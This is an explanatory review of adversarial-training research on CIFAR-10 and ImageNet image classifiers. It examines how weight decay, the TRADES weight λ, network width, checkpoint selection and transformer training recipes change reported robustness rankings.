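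The timing of the learning rate drops does not explain the whole gap in robust accuracy between networks trained with low weight decay and those trained with 0.0005. Networks with less weight decay learn faster at first and overfit earlier, so they may already be past their best by epoch 100, when the learning rate drops. Pang and colleagues therefore repeated the runs at 0.0001 and 0.0002 with the drops at epochs 40 and 45, before overfitting began. Clean accuracy matched that of the network with a weight decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower.

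Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay but missed this effect. Their search started at 0.0005 and went up, mostly in factors of ten, so it left out the two lower values that most of the 21 methods used. It raised the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18 by only 0.3 points. Anyone reading that result alone would have thought weight decay unimportant for an early-stopped network. (For the end of training, their paper gives two figures for the best weight decay, 44.8% in one table and 48.6% in another.)

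Other researchers also found that a weight decay of 0.0005 worked best on different networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), which was concurrent with Pang and colleagues' work, tested values from zero to 0.005 on a WRN-28-10. The best was again 0.0005, and training without weight decay scored 5.06 points lower. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a network called DS-Net scored 54.14% under 20-step PGD at 0.0005, but only 49.69% at 0.0004 and 52.67% at 0.0006. Its clean accuracy also peaked at 0.0005, but moving to 0.0004 lowered it by only 0.39 points, compared with 4.45 for robust accuracy.

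The value that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used throughout, 0.0005, therefore suits ordinary CIFAR-10 images well. Whether it also suits flipped ones is unknown.

### How TRADES lost and regained its lead

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES with both its original weight decay of 0.0002 and the higher value, leaving the weight λ unchanged. The table gives AutoAttack scores for a WRN-34-10 at a radius of 8/255.

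| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.72 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 51.54 | 53.80 |

TRADES leads in both columns, by 2.82 and 1.61 points. But if each method keeps the setting from its own published code, PGD training at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 0.65 points. Taking 0.0005 as the best setting for both, the shortfall is zero for PGD training and 2.26 points for TRADES, so

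$$51.54-52.19=(53.80-52.19)-(2.26-0)=-0.65$$

TRADES does better than PGD training whenever the two use the same weight decay, although PGD training looks better in the first comparison.

The two methods also differ in how they treat batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using their mean and variance. While creating adversarial examples, PGD training computes these statistics from the current batch ("train mode"), and TRADES uses stored averages ("eval mode"). This difference does not cause the reversal, which also occurs when both methods use the same mode. In train mode, PGD training scores 52.19% at a weight decay of 0.0005, and TRADES scores 50.94% at the lower weight decay and 53.83% at the higher one. In eval mode, PGD training scores 51.93%, and TRADES scores 51.54% and 53.80%.

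Random variation is a more serious concern. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If that also holds here, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. PGD training's 0.65-point lead is then only about two standard deviations, while TRADES' 1.61-point lead at equal weight decay is about five.

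The reversal also depends on which trained network represents the original TRADES. The network that Zhang and colleagues released scored 53.08% on the AutoAttack leaderboard at a radius of 0.031, just below 8/255. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the original weight decay, it reached only 51.85% at that radius. The released network would therefore probably still have beaten PGD training with a weight decay of 0.0005. At that higher weight decay, five retrained TRADES networks averaged 54.28%, 1.2 points more than the released network.

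Pang and colleagues write that changing the weight decay improved TRADES by about 4 points under AutoAttack. In their tables, the gains range from 1.99 to 3.80 points across two radii, two network widths and the two normalisation modes. The figure of about 4 points fits WRN-34-20 in eval mode, but the gains for WRN-34-10 were all below 3 points.

Unequal weight decay may also explain why PGD training outperformed TRADES in Rice and colleagues' experiments. They used a weight decay of 0.0005 for PGD training but ran the public TRADES code, whose default is 0.0002. Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for both methods, stopped both early, and attacked the networks with most of AutoAttack's gradient-based component and another strong attack. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy and PGD training reached 50.80%.

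Even that comparison did not tune the training radius. When Gowal and colleagues raised it from 8/255 to 9.6/255, still testing at 8/255, PGD training reached 51.81% robust accuracy, almost matching TRADES trained at 8/255. But TRADES also improved, to 52.80%, at a training radius of 8.8/255. TRADES therefore leads by about a point when the radius is tuned for both methods, although tuning it only for PGD training would make them look equal.

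The same increase in weight decay improved robustness less for faster methods. On a WRN-34-10 in train mode, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.47 points for PGD training and 2.89 for TRADES, but by only 1.42 for "free" adversarial training and 1.07 for Wong and colleagues' one-step method. The two fast methods ran for 24 and 15 epochs, which may have left them less time to overfit. A benchmark that fixed weight decay at 0.0002 for all four methods would therefore understate the robustness of PGD training the most.

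### Activation functions, optimizers and batch size

Using the same weight decay throughout can also distort a comparison of network components. Pang and colleagues tried eight activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied between layers, in a ResNet-18. Four of them (ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh) did much worse at a weight decay of 0.0005, so they lowered it to 0.00005 for those four. ELU then scored 52.08% under 10-step PGD and tanh 49.12%, compared with 53.58% for the standard ReLU.

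Pang and colleagues inferred that CIFAR-10 networks prefer activation functions that never return negative values. The evidence for this is weak. The four functions that needed less weight decay all return negative values, and a finer search might have raised their scores. Leaky ReLU, which also returns negative values but worked at the usual weight decay, scored only 0.33 points below ReLU.

Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, scored 54.30%, but its advantage was smaller on wider networks. Gowal and colleagues found no general benefit from smoothness. SiLU, another smooth function, improved their WRN-28-10 by 0.8 points, but the ranking of the other activation functions changed when they added unlabelled training images.

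The two groups also got different results with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Pang and colleagues' score under AutoAttack rose by 0.81 points with smoothing on a WRN-34-10. In Gowal and colleagues' runs, the score went up and down without a clear pattern as they increased the smoothing.

Variants of stochastic gradient descent scored within about half a point of each other on the WRN-34-10. Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, scored 46.52% and 45.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.19% for the default. As with the ResNet-18, neither had a tuned learning rate. The DS-Net experiments have a similar limitation and a larger gap. Four alternatives scored between 37% and 41% under 20-step PGD, compared with 54.14% for stochastic gradient descent.

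*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) studies Muon, a newer optimizer that equalises the strength of an update across directions in each weight matrix. On CIFAR-10, Muon reached about 40–44% robust accuracy against a combination of attack norms by epochs 10 to 15, while stochastic gradient descent was still at 25–35% and AdamW at 30–38%. Muon did not prevent robust overfitting late in training, so a comparison at epoch 15 might favour it more than a comparison of best checkpoints.

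Pang and colleagues found that a batch size of 128 worked best for both networks. Gowal and colleagues scaled the learning rate less steeply, to 0.2 at a batch size of 512, and their WRN-28-10 did 0.88 points better there than at 128. The difference between the networks may explain some of the disagreement, but Pang and colleagues may also have missed a better learning rate, since they tried only 0.1 and 0.4 at 512.

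### One recipe for eleven architectures

Pang and colleagues' ranking of architectures has the same weakness they found in other papers. They trained eleven convolutional architectures with one recipe and reported that DenseNets had the highest clean and robust accuracy. On AutoAttack, DenseNet-121 scored 51.58%, while ResNet-18, SENet-18, GoogLeNet and DPN-26 scored between 48.50% and 48.73%.

The order of those four means very little, because their spread of 0.23 points is no larger than the variation Gowal and colleagues measured between repeated runs. DenseNet-121's lead of almost 3 points is much too large to be chance, but it is smaller than the 3.47 points WRN-34-10 gained when its weight decay rose from 0.0002 to 0.0005. Training settings that suited DenseNets unusually well could therefore have produced much of the lead.

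The default recipe also suited some architectures better than others. Gowal and colleagues say that learning-rate schedules like this one, with a few sudden drops, were tuned over years on wide residual networks. Some researchers changed weight decay for other designs. *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (2021) follows Rice and colleagues' recipe, with a weight decay of 0.0005, for most of its CIFAR-10 networks but uses 0.0002 for the lightweight ones. Finding out whether DenseNets remain ahead would require a separate hyperparameter search for each architecture.

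Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or training methods. They showed that the higher weight decay also helped TRADES and the two fast methods, but they ran all of these experiments on CIFAR-10. They recommend their baseline for that dataset and ask other researchers to retrain older defences with tuned settings.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Early stopping also requires choosing which images to use to select the best checkpoint. Selecting the checkpoint that scores highest on the test images makes the final test score slightly too high. Rice and colleagues measured this effect by holding out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. The ResNet-18 checkpoint that did best on those images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

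Pang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD and do not mention a held-out set for choosing it. Their plots show test accuracy during training, so they probably chose it using the test images. If the resulting bias is about 0.2 points, as in Rice and colleagues' experiment, it is too small to explain the 3.47-point difference between weight decays. It could matter for differences of a few tenths of a point, such as those between batch-normalisation modes. Comparing many recipes on the test images adds further bias that the 0.2-point figure does not include.

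Gowal and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping a validation set separate from the training and test images. They trained two networks for each setting, ran 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images during training and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. They ran the final attacks on the full test set. Under this stricter procedure, a weight decay of 0.0005 again worked best and TRADES again outperformed PGD training, so test-set selection is unlikely to have produced either result.

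Early stopping on attacked validation images is still in use. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes this procedure, with PGD as the attack during training and AutoAttack as the test for the final networks. Using a weaker attack to choose the checkpoint saves time, but it can favour networks that resist only that attack. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to misclassified images, and it scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

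Later work made the exact stopping point less critical. Gowal and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training and tested the network with those averaged weights. This raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points and kept it near its peak for about 25 epochs. Combining the averaging with TRADES, SiLU and a batch size of 512, they reached 56.86% robust accuracy with a WRN-34-20, compared with 54.39% for Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES network of the same size. Pang and colleagues' recipe had therefore corrected one large shortfall, but its score was still well below the best achievable.

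*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) proposes adjusting weight decay during training, after finding that small fixed values led to robust overfitting on a WRN-28-10. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

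## Wider networks and the strength of robust regularisation

The weight λ in the TRADES loss sets how strongly training penalises predictions that change under attack. Zhang and colleagues chose λ = 6 using a ResNet-18 and then applied it to the much wider WRN-34-10. Wu and colleagues found that raising λ to 18 improved the wider network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.25 points under 20-step PGD. This also changed the ranking, since a network half as wide had scored slightly higher at λ = 6.

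The width of a convolutional network is the number of channels in its layers. The last number in a name such as WRN-34-10 is the width factor, so WRN-34-10 has ten times as many channels per layer as WRN-34-1.

### Perturbation stability

Robust accuracy requires a network's answers to be both correct and stable, and Wu and colleagues measure the two separately. They call an image stable if no perturbation within the radius changes the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Perturbation stability is the share of images that are stable, and the robust images are those in both sets:

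$$S_{\text{robust}}=S_{\text{correct}}\cap S_{\text{stable}}$$

A network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable, but it has to lose some of that stability to learn the classes. Wu and colleagues argue that the trade-off in adversarial training is between clean accuracy and stability, rather than between clean and robust accuracy as usually described, and that robust accuracy results from this trade-off. They also attribute robust overfitting mainly to falling stability late in training.

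Clean accuracy C and stability P limit robust accuracy R but do not determine it, because R depends on how much the two sets overlap. It follows from the definition that

$$C+P-100\%\ \le\ R\ \le\ \min(C,P)$$

For WRN-34-10 at λ = 6, C is 84.90% and P is 67.25%, so R must lie between 52.15% and 67.25%. The measured value was 54.18%, close to the lower end, which means that most of the misclassified images counted as stable. The attack may be partly responsible, because PGD raises the loss on the correct label and does little to move an image from one wrong label to another. It may therefore overstate stability on images the network already misclassifies.

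### Robust accuracy at three widths

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks with width factors of 1, 5 and 10, using TRADES with λ at 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. They repeated each run three times. They trained every network for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, and halved the learning rate every epoch after the 75th to limit overfitting. The table gives average scores in per cent at an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

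| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (default) | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 6 (default) | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 6 (default) | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

At λ = 6, the widest network had 8.64 points more clean accuracy than the narrowest but 2.08 points less stability. Stability fell with width at all six values of λ. But at their best values of λ, the three networks had almost the same stability, about 72%, and the wider ones did better because they classified more images correctly.

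Raising λ from 6 to 18 lowered the widest network's clean accuracy by 2.69 points. But the share of images that it classified correctly without attack and wrongly under attack fell more, by 4.94 points, so robust accuracy rose by 2.25 points. For the narrowest network, raising λ from 9 to 18 lowered clean accuracy by 3.65 points and that share by only 2.66 points, so robust accuracy fell.

The tuning shortfalls at the default λ = 6 are therefore 0.20, 1.16 and 2.25 points for width factors 1, 5 and 10. Width 1 comes last both at the default and when each network has its best λ. At the default, width 5 leads width 10 by 0.27 points, but this is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the two are best treated as tied. When each has its best λ, width 10 leads by 0.82 points. This lead is more secure, because width 10 beat the best score of width 5 at every λ from 12 to 21.

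Whether the ranking of widths changes with λ also depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested some of the networks with FAB, Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the network's scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one. Under all three, width 10 already led width 5 at λ = 6, by 0.55 to 0.88 points. In these tests, raising λ to 18 improved the widest network under all four attacks, but the gain was largest under PGD, at 2.06 points, compared with 1.38 under FAB, 0.55 under Carlini–Wagner and 0.40 under Square Attack.

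### The theoretical argument

Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability through the local Lipschitz constant, here the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the image anywhere within the perturbation radius. They use neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. For a network with H layers of width m, the argument runs as follows:

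1. If the local Lipschitz constant is K, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most εK. A small K therefore keeps the stability penalty small.
2. In a network with ReLU activations, the gradient with respect to the image is a product of the weight matrices and of diagonal matrices that record which units are active.
3. At the random starting weights, the norm of this product is at most of order √(mH).
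4. Training and the perturbation change the product by at most the order of (R/√m + ε)^{1/3} H² √(m log m), where R/√m is the distance each weight matrix may move from its starting point.
5. If R/√m + ε is small enough, this change is no larger than the first term, so K is at most of order √(mH).

With depth fixed, the bound on K grows with the square root of the width, so a tenfold increase in width raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2.

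The assumptions are restrictive. The network is fully connected, its first and last layers stay fixed, and the perturbation is measured in the l2 norm. The width must be at least the number of input values. The last step also requires

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt m}+\epsilon\ \le\ \frac{c}{H^6(\log m)^3}$$

for a small constant c. With 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the theorem covers only perturbations far smaller than those in the experiments.

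The result is also an upper bound, so it allows K to grow with width but does not prove that it does, although Wu and colleagues write that the constant "scales as the square root of the network width". The bound does not include λ, so the theory cannot be used to work out how much λ should change. Wu and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. They recorded the largest gradient over the ten attack steps at each training update, and wider WideResNets generally had larger values.

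Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived a different dependence on width for networks whose weights barely move. With the same kind of starting weights, their bound contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3m}{o}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+1$$

where o is the number of outputs. It rises with width up to m = H³/2 and then falls towards a constant. In experiments on MNIST, with fully connected networks from 16 to 16,384 units wide, sensitivity to perturbations also rose and then fell. This weakens the claim that extra width must make a network less stable. It does not overturn Wu and colleagues' measurements, because Zhu and colleagues studied the average effect of random perturbations, whereas adversarial training deals with the worst case. (They also use the name "perturbation stability" for a quantity that is larger when a network is less stable.)

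### Ordinary adversarial training and other datasets

PGD adversarial training has no λ, so Wu and colleagues rewrote its loss to include one:

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\max\big(L(x+\delta)-L(x),\,0\big)$$

Here L(x) is the loss on the clean image and L(x + δ) is the loss on the attacked one. At λ = 1, the clean terms cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on attacked images. The outer maximum handles the rare cases where the attack fails to raise the loss.

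They tried five values of λ from 1 to 2. The best value again rose with width, from 1.25 for width 1 to 1.75 for width 5 and 2 for width 10. At λ = 1, width 5 led width 10 by 50.87% to 50.12%, but at their best values width 10 led by 55.78% to 54.36%. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the one with TRADES, because width 5 was ahead at every λ except 2. Between 1.75 and 2, the widest network's robust accuracy rose by 2.13 points, although its clean accuracy fell by 0.11 and its stability rose by only 0.04. Since 2 was the largest value tested, testing larger values could show whether the jump was real.

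On CIFAR-100, tuning λ again changed the order of the two wider WideResNets under PGD. Width 5 led by 0.25 points at λ = 6, but width 10 led by 1.41 points with λ tuned, reaching 32.98%. For DenseNet-BC-40, a 40-layer DenseNet, the best λ was 6 for the narrow version and 12 for the wide one, but the wide version gained only 0.34 points. In an ImageNet test using the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, the wider of two networks had higher clean accuracy and lower stability. Both networks had λ = 1, so this test supports the finding about stability but not the advice to raise λ.

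The best λ also depends on the rest of the training method. With adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training, WRN-34-10 did best at λ = 12, scoring 59.34%, compared with 59.01% at 6 and 58.72% at 18. Using the value of 18 from plain TRADES would therefore have given a slightly worse result than keeping the default of 6.

### Choosing λ during training

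Testing six values of λ on WRN-34-10 took 192 GPU hours. To avoid this cost, Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR). They first tune λ on a very narrow network and record ζ, the ratio of its clean loss to its stability penalty at the end of training. When they train a wider network, they update λ after each batch:

$$\lambda_t=\max\!\Big(\lambda_{t-1}+0.1\Big(\zeta-\frac{\ell_{\text{clean}}}{\ell_{\text{stab}}}\Big),\,0\Big)$$

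The method raises λ when the stability penalty is too large relative to the clean loss. It therefore transfers the balance between the two terms from one network to another, while allowing λ to differ between them.

WAR set λ to 9.12, 14.37 and 16.43 for width factors 1, 5 and 10. Robust accuracy was within 0.05 points of the manual search result at every width. WRN-34-10 took 50 GPU hours, including 18 for the narrow network.

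Under AutoAttack, the WAR version of WRN-34-10 scored 54.73%, which is 1.65 points more than the TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released. The learning-rate schedules also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to λ alone. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES networks with a better weight decay, kept λ at 6, and came within half a point of the WAR score. Much of the gain was therefore available without changing λ. Neither comparison shows what tuning λ and weight decay together would achieve.

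### Does width help?

Wu and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust, although their title, *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, could suggest otherwise. Increasing the width factor from 1 to 10 raised robust accuracy at every λ they tried, by 6.37 points at the default and by 8.42 with λ tuned for each network. Their results also support the narrower claim that some of the benefit of extra width may not appear at a λ chosen for a small network. Under PGD, increasing the width factor from 5 to 10 gained nothing at λ = 6 and 0.82 points after tuning.

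*Benefits of Overparameterized Convolutional Residual Networks* (2022) compares networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, varying the regularisation weight λ with network size to keep clean accuracy similar. With 34 layers, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 46.14% at width factor 1 to 51.63% at 2 and 55.28% at 4. Wider networks were also more robust at the three smaller depths. Networks with width factor 4 still had clean accuracy 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than those with width factor 1, but the gains in robust accuracy were several times larger. Because λ was tuned to match clean accuracy rather than to maximise robust accuracy, these figures do not measure how much robust accuracy is lost when λ is poorly tuned.

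The placement of the extra channels also matters. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that adding width or depth did not always improve robustness, and that reducing capacity in the last group of layers could make large WideResNets more robust. Changing λ alone may therefore not make the best use of a larger network.

### Larger models and larger datasets

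Studies of how robustness grows with model size have mostly kept the strength of regularisation fixed. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, from WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters to WRN-70-16 with 266 million. They varied the loss, activation function, number of attack steps, weight averaging and use of synthetic images, but do not list the TRADES weight among these settings. They fitted a power law to the best network at each level of compute and found an exponent of 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise an accuracy of 50% to only about 51.2%.

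If the largest networks needed a larger λ, this curve would be too flat. But the amount of data may matter more. Debenedetti and colleagues found that model size mattered more when they added a million synthetic images, while the choice between PGD training and TRADES mattered less.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adjusted some settings for scale. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and chose the learning rate and batch size by a search for each range of dataset size. The TRADES weight stayed at 5 and weight decay at 0.0005 for every network. For images of a given quality, they modelled the loss as

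$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B}{D^{q}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. Following it, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and the same training compute, had scored about a point less.

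The smaller network did better because it trained on more data, so this is not evidence that size hurts. But the fixed λ could have biased the fitted curve. If large networks fell further short of their best at λ = 5 than small ones did, the curve would understate the benefit of extra parameters, and networks sized from it would be too small. The curve was fitted to the TRADES loss at λ = 5, so networks trained with another λ would have been optimising a different loss. Nobody has repeated the fit with λ adjusted for size, and Wu and colleagues' results on 50,000 images may not carry over to 100 million.

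At the largest scale, one comparison shows a gain from size with no change in the training recipe. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on about a billion images. They used a loss with no separate stability term and took most of their settings from earlier work on ordinary training. They released weights for two model sizes trained on the same schedule. Both have 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, but the larger has 71.0% robust accuracy and the smaller 69.8%. The larger network lost fewer correct answers under attack, whereas widening at a fixed λ had the opposite effect in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The two studies differ in architecture, data and loss, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

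Recent work still commonly keeps settings fixed, for different reasons. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) varies width over ten levels and holds the other architectural settings constant to attribute any difference to the number of parameters alone. That attribution also requires the training settings to suit every width equally well. *Generalist++* (2025) reuses two of its training method's CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to save tuning, and still reports better results than its baselines on ImageNet. These results show that the reused values are usable, but they may not be the best ones.

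*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that networks trained by reinforcement learning lose much of their robustness advantage over conventionally trained ones on harder datasets. The paper links this loss to limited network capacity, but notes that separate tuning might restore some of the advantage.

Outside robustness research, the maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a standard way to carry some settings from small networks to large ones. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that μP rescales the starting weights and learning rates so that activations, gradients and weight updates stay a similar size as the network widens. A learning rate tuned on a small network then also works on a large one. But *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which used μP for this purpose, notes that the approach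 generally does not work for regularisation parameters, which include λ and weight decay.

Weight decay can also need to change with width in ordinary training. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes vision transformers of increasing width trained on CIFAR images. For the standard version, the largest weight decay tried worked best at every width from 384 upwards, so the best value may be higher still. The paper suggests that wide models need stronger regularisation when the training set stays at 50,000 images, and that the problem may be less severe on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many.

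## Vision transformers trained with settings made for convolutional networks

On ImageNet, a small vision transformer can be less robust than a convolutional network of similar size, equally robust, or more robust, depending on how it was trained. The two kinds of network need very different settings in ordinary training, and neither set works reliably in adversarial training. In several experiments, training failed outright with copied settings.

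### Patches, attention and heavy augmentation

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each layer combines neighbouring pixels and treats every part of the image alike. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels for a 224 × 224 image, and turns each patch into a vector. Its attention layers combine information from all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. This design has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, so the network has to learn one from data and overfits easily on a dataset the size of ImageNet. The usual remedy is heavy data augmentation. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another, RandAugment applies random changes such as rotation or brightening, and Random Erasing blanks out part of the image. DeiT, a transformer designed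 to train on ImageNet without extra data, uses all four, and its recipe has been reused for many later networks.

### Behind, level and ahead

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared DeiT-S (22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (25 million). Earlier studies had often compared a small convolutional network with a much larger transformer. Bai and colleagues trained both networks for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. ResNet-50 trained without trouble in its usual setup. DeiT-S, trained with AdamW and all the heavy augmentations except Random Erasing, reached only about 4% accuracy under 5-step PGD. They concluded that augmentation and attack together made the images too hard to learn. When they gradually strengthened the augmentation over the first ten epochs, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

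DeiT-S trained stably with the convolutional network's settings (stochastic gradient descent, sudden drops in the learning rate and no heavy augmentation), but its accuracy under 100-step PGD was only 31.9%, compared with 40.32% with gradual augmentation. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 32.26%, slightly above the transformer with convolutional settings and 8 points below the transformer with its own settings.

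When Bai and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use, its AutoAttack score rose from 26.41% to 35.51%, matching DeiT-S at 35.50%. They concluded that convolutional networks are as robust as transformers if they adopt transformers' training recipes. The term "training recipes" is loose, because GELU is part of the network and the actual training settings did not work on ResNet-50. AdamW made its adversarial training collapse, and heavy augmentation made it unstable.

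Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, removed the heavy augmentation and kept only random crops, flips and colour changes. They also raised weight decay from DeiT's 0.05 to 0.5 and increased the training radius linearly from zero to 4/255 over the first ten epochs. The table gives their comparison, in per cent, under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255.

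| Network and recipe | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU, usual convolutional settings | 100 | 67.38 | 35.53 | – |
| DeiT-S, DeiT's own recipe | 110 | 66.30 | 32.70 | −2.83 |
| DeiT-S, gradual augmentation | 100 | 66.50 | 35.50 | −0.03 |
| DeiT-S, light recipe | 110 | 66.80 | 37.90 | +2.37 |

The 100-epoch results come from Bai and colleagues, whose own paper gives 35.51% for ResNet-50. Someone who saw only one of the three DeiT-S rows would have drawn a different conclusion about transformers depending on which row it was. Clean accuracy varies by only half a point across the three recipes, so it would not have revealed that the conclusion depended on the recipe.

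Debenedetti and colleagues trained a usable network with DeiT's own recipe, although a very similar recipe had failed for Bai and colleagues. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect the difference came from the learning-rate warm-up, which lasted ten epochs in their runs and five in the failed one. If they are right, DeiT-S looked untrainable rather than merely 3 points worse because of a minor detail of the schedule.

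### How the light recipe was found

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes because searching on the full dataset would have taken too much compute. Most were versions of XCiT-N12, a transformer with 3 million parameters. XCiT's attention works across the features of the patch vectors instead of across patches, and the network includes some small convolutions. They scored each network by its accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks.

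The search covered all sixteen combinations of the four heavy augmentations. Removing all four raised robust accuracy from 35.38% to 39.22% and clean accuracy from 56.64% to 66.78%. Raising the radius gradually over 20 epochs improved robust accuracy from 30.48% to 34.88% in a separate set of runs. A weight decay of 0.5 gave 42.02%, more than a point above any other value tried.

Debenedetti and colleagues then added the changes one at a time to XCiT-S12, a version with 26 million parameters, on all of ImageNet. Its AutoAttack score started at 28.70% with the standard transformer recipe. The radius warm-up added 0.66 points, lighter augmentation 9.42 and higher weight decay 3.00, bringing the score to 41.78%. Each gain might differ if the changes came in another order. For example, they suggest that higher weight decay may help mainly because it replaces some of the regularisation lost by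 using lighter augmentation.

They also looked for a reason why the recipe matters so much. Training on ImageNet usually relies on an attack with one or two steps, which may be much weaker than the worst case. They measured the gap as

$$d_k=\frac{L(x+\delta_k)-L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

where δ_k is the perturbation found by PGD with k steps, and 200 steps stand in for the strongest possible attack. A value near zero means that the short attack is almost as good as the long one. One-step attacks came much closer to the 200-step result on XCiT-S12 with the light recipe than with the standard one, throughout training. The recipe therefore appears to change how strong the training attack is, as well as how well the network learns from it. This is a correlation across a few networks, but it fits the finding that the more robust networks also had the more effective training attacks.

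The number of attack steps used in training also changed whether a larger network ranked above a smaller one. With one-step training, XCiT-L12, which has 104 million parameters, scored 43.78% under AutoAttack, below the 45.24% of XCiT-M12, which has 46 million. Two-step training raised XCiT-L12 to 47.60%. XCiT-M12 was still trained with one step, so the extra step may account for some of the larger network's final lead.

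### Whether ResNet-50 had an equal chance

DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 2.37 points after a search for transformer settings, but nobody ran a similar search for ResNet-50. Debenedetti and colleagues took its score from Bai and colleagues, who had used standard ResNet settings and changed only the activation function. Switching from DeiT's own recipe to the light recipe raised the transformer's score by 5.20 points, more than twice its final lead. DeiT-S may still have room to improve, because the search was run on XCiT instead. ResNet-50 would match it if better tuning raised ResNet-50's score by 2.37 points more than it raised DeiT-S's. That is plausible, since Pang and colleagues gained more than 2.37 points on CIFAR-10 by changing only a wide ResNet's weight decay.

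Two other results suggest that the ResNet-50 settings were not close to the best. At a radius of 8/255, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a GELU ResNet-50 with Bai and colleagues' setup, and it did worse than an ordinary ReLU ResNet-50 that another group had released. Under the l2 norm with a radius of 3, the GELU network scored only 0.76 points higher than that group's ReLU network, whereas GELU had scored 9.10 points higher than ReLU in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Part of the 9.10-point gain may therefore have come from training settings that suited ReLU badly.

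The gap between the two architectures was also smaller in the l2 experiment, where DeiT-S scored 36.20% with the light recipe and the GELU ResNet-50 scored 35.60%. Debenedetti and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, and this lead is too small to be meaningful. Sampling error is less likely to explain the 2.37-point lead in the l-infinity comparison. But that comparison is between a score on 5,000 images and one on all 50,000 validation images, and Debenedetti and colleagues chose their checkpoint by its accuracy on test images under a one-step attack.

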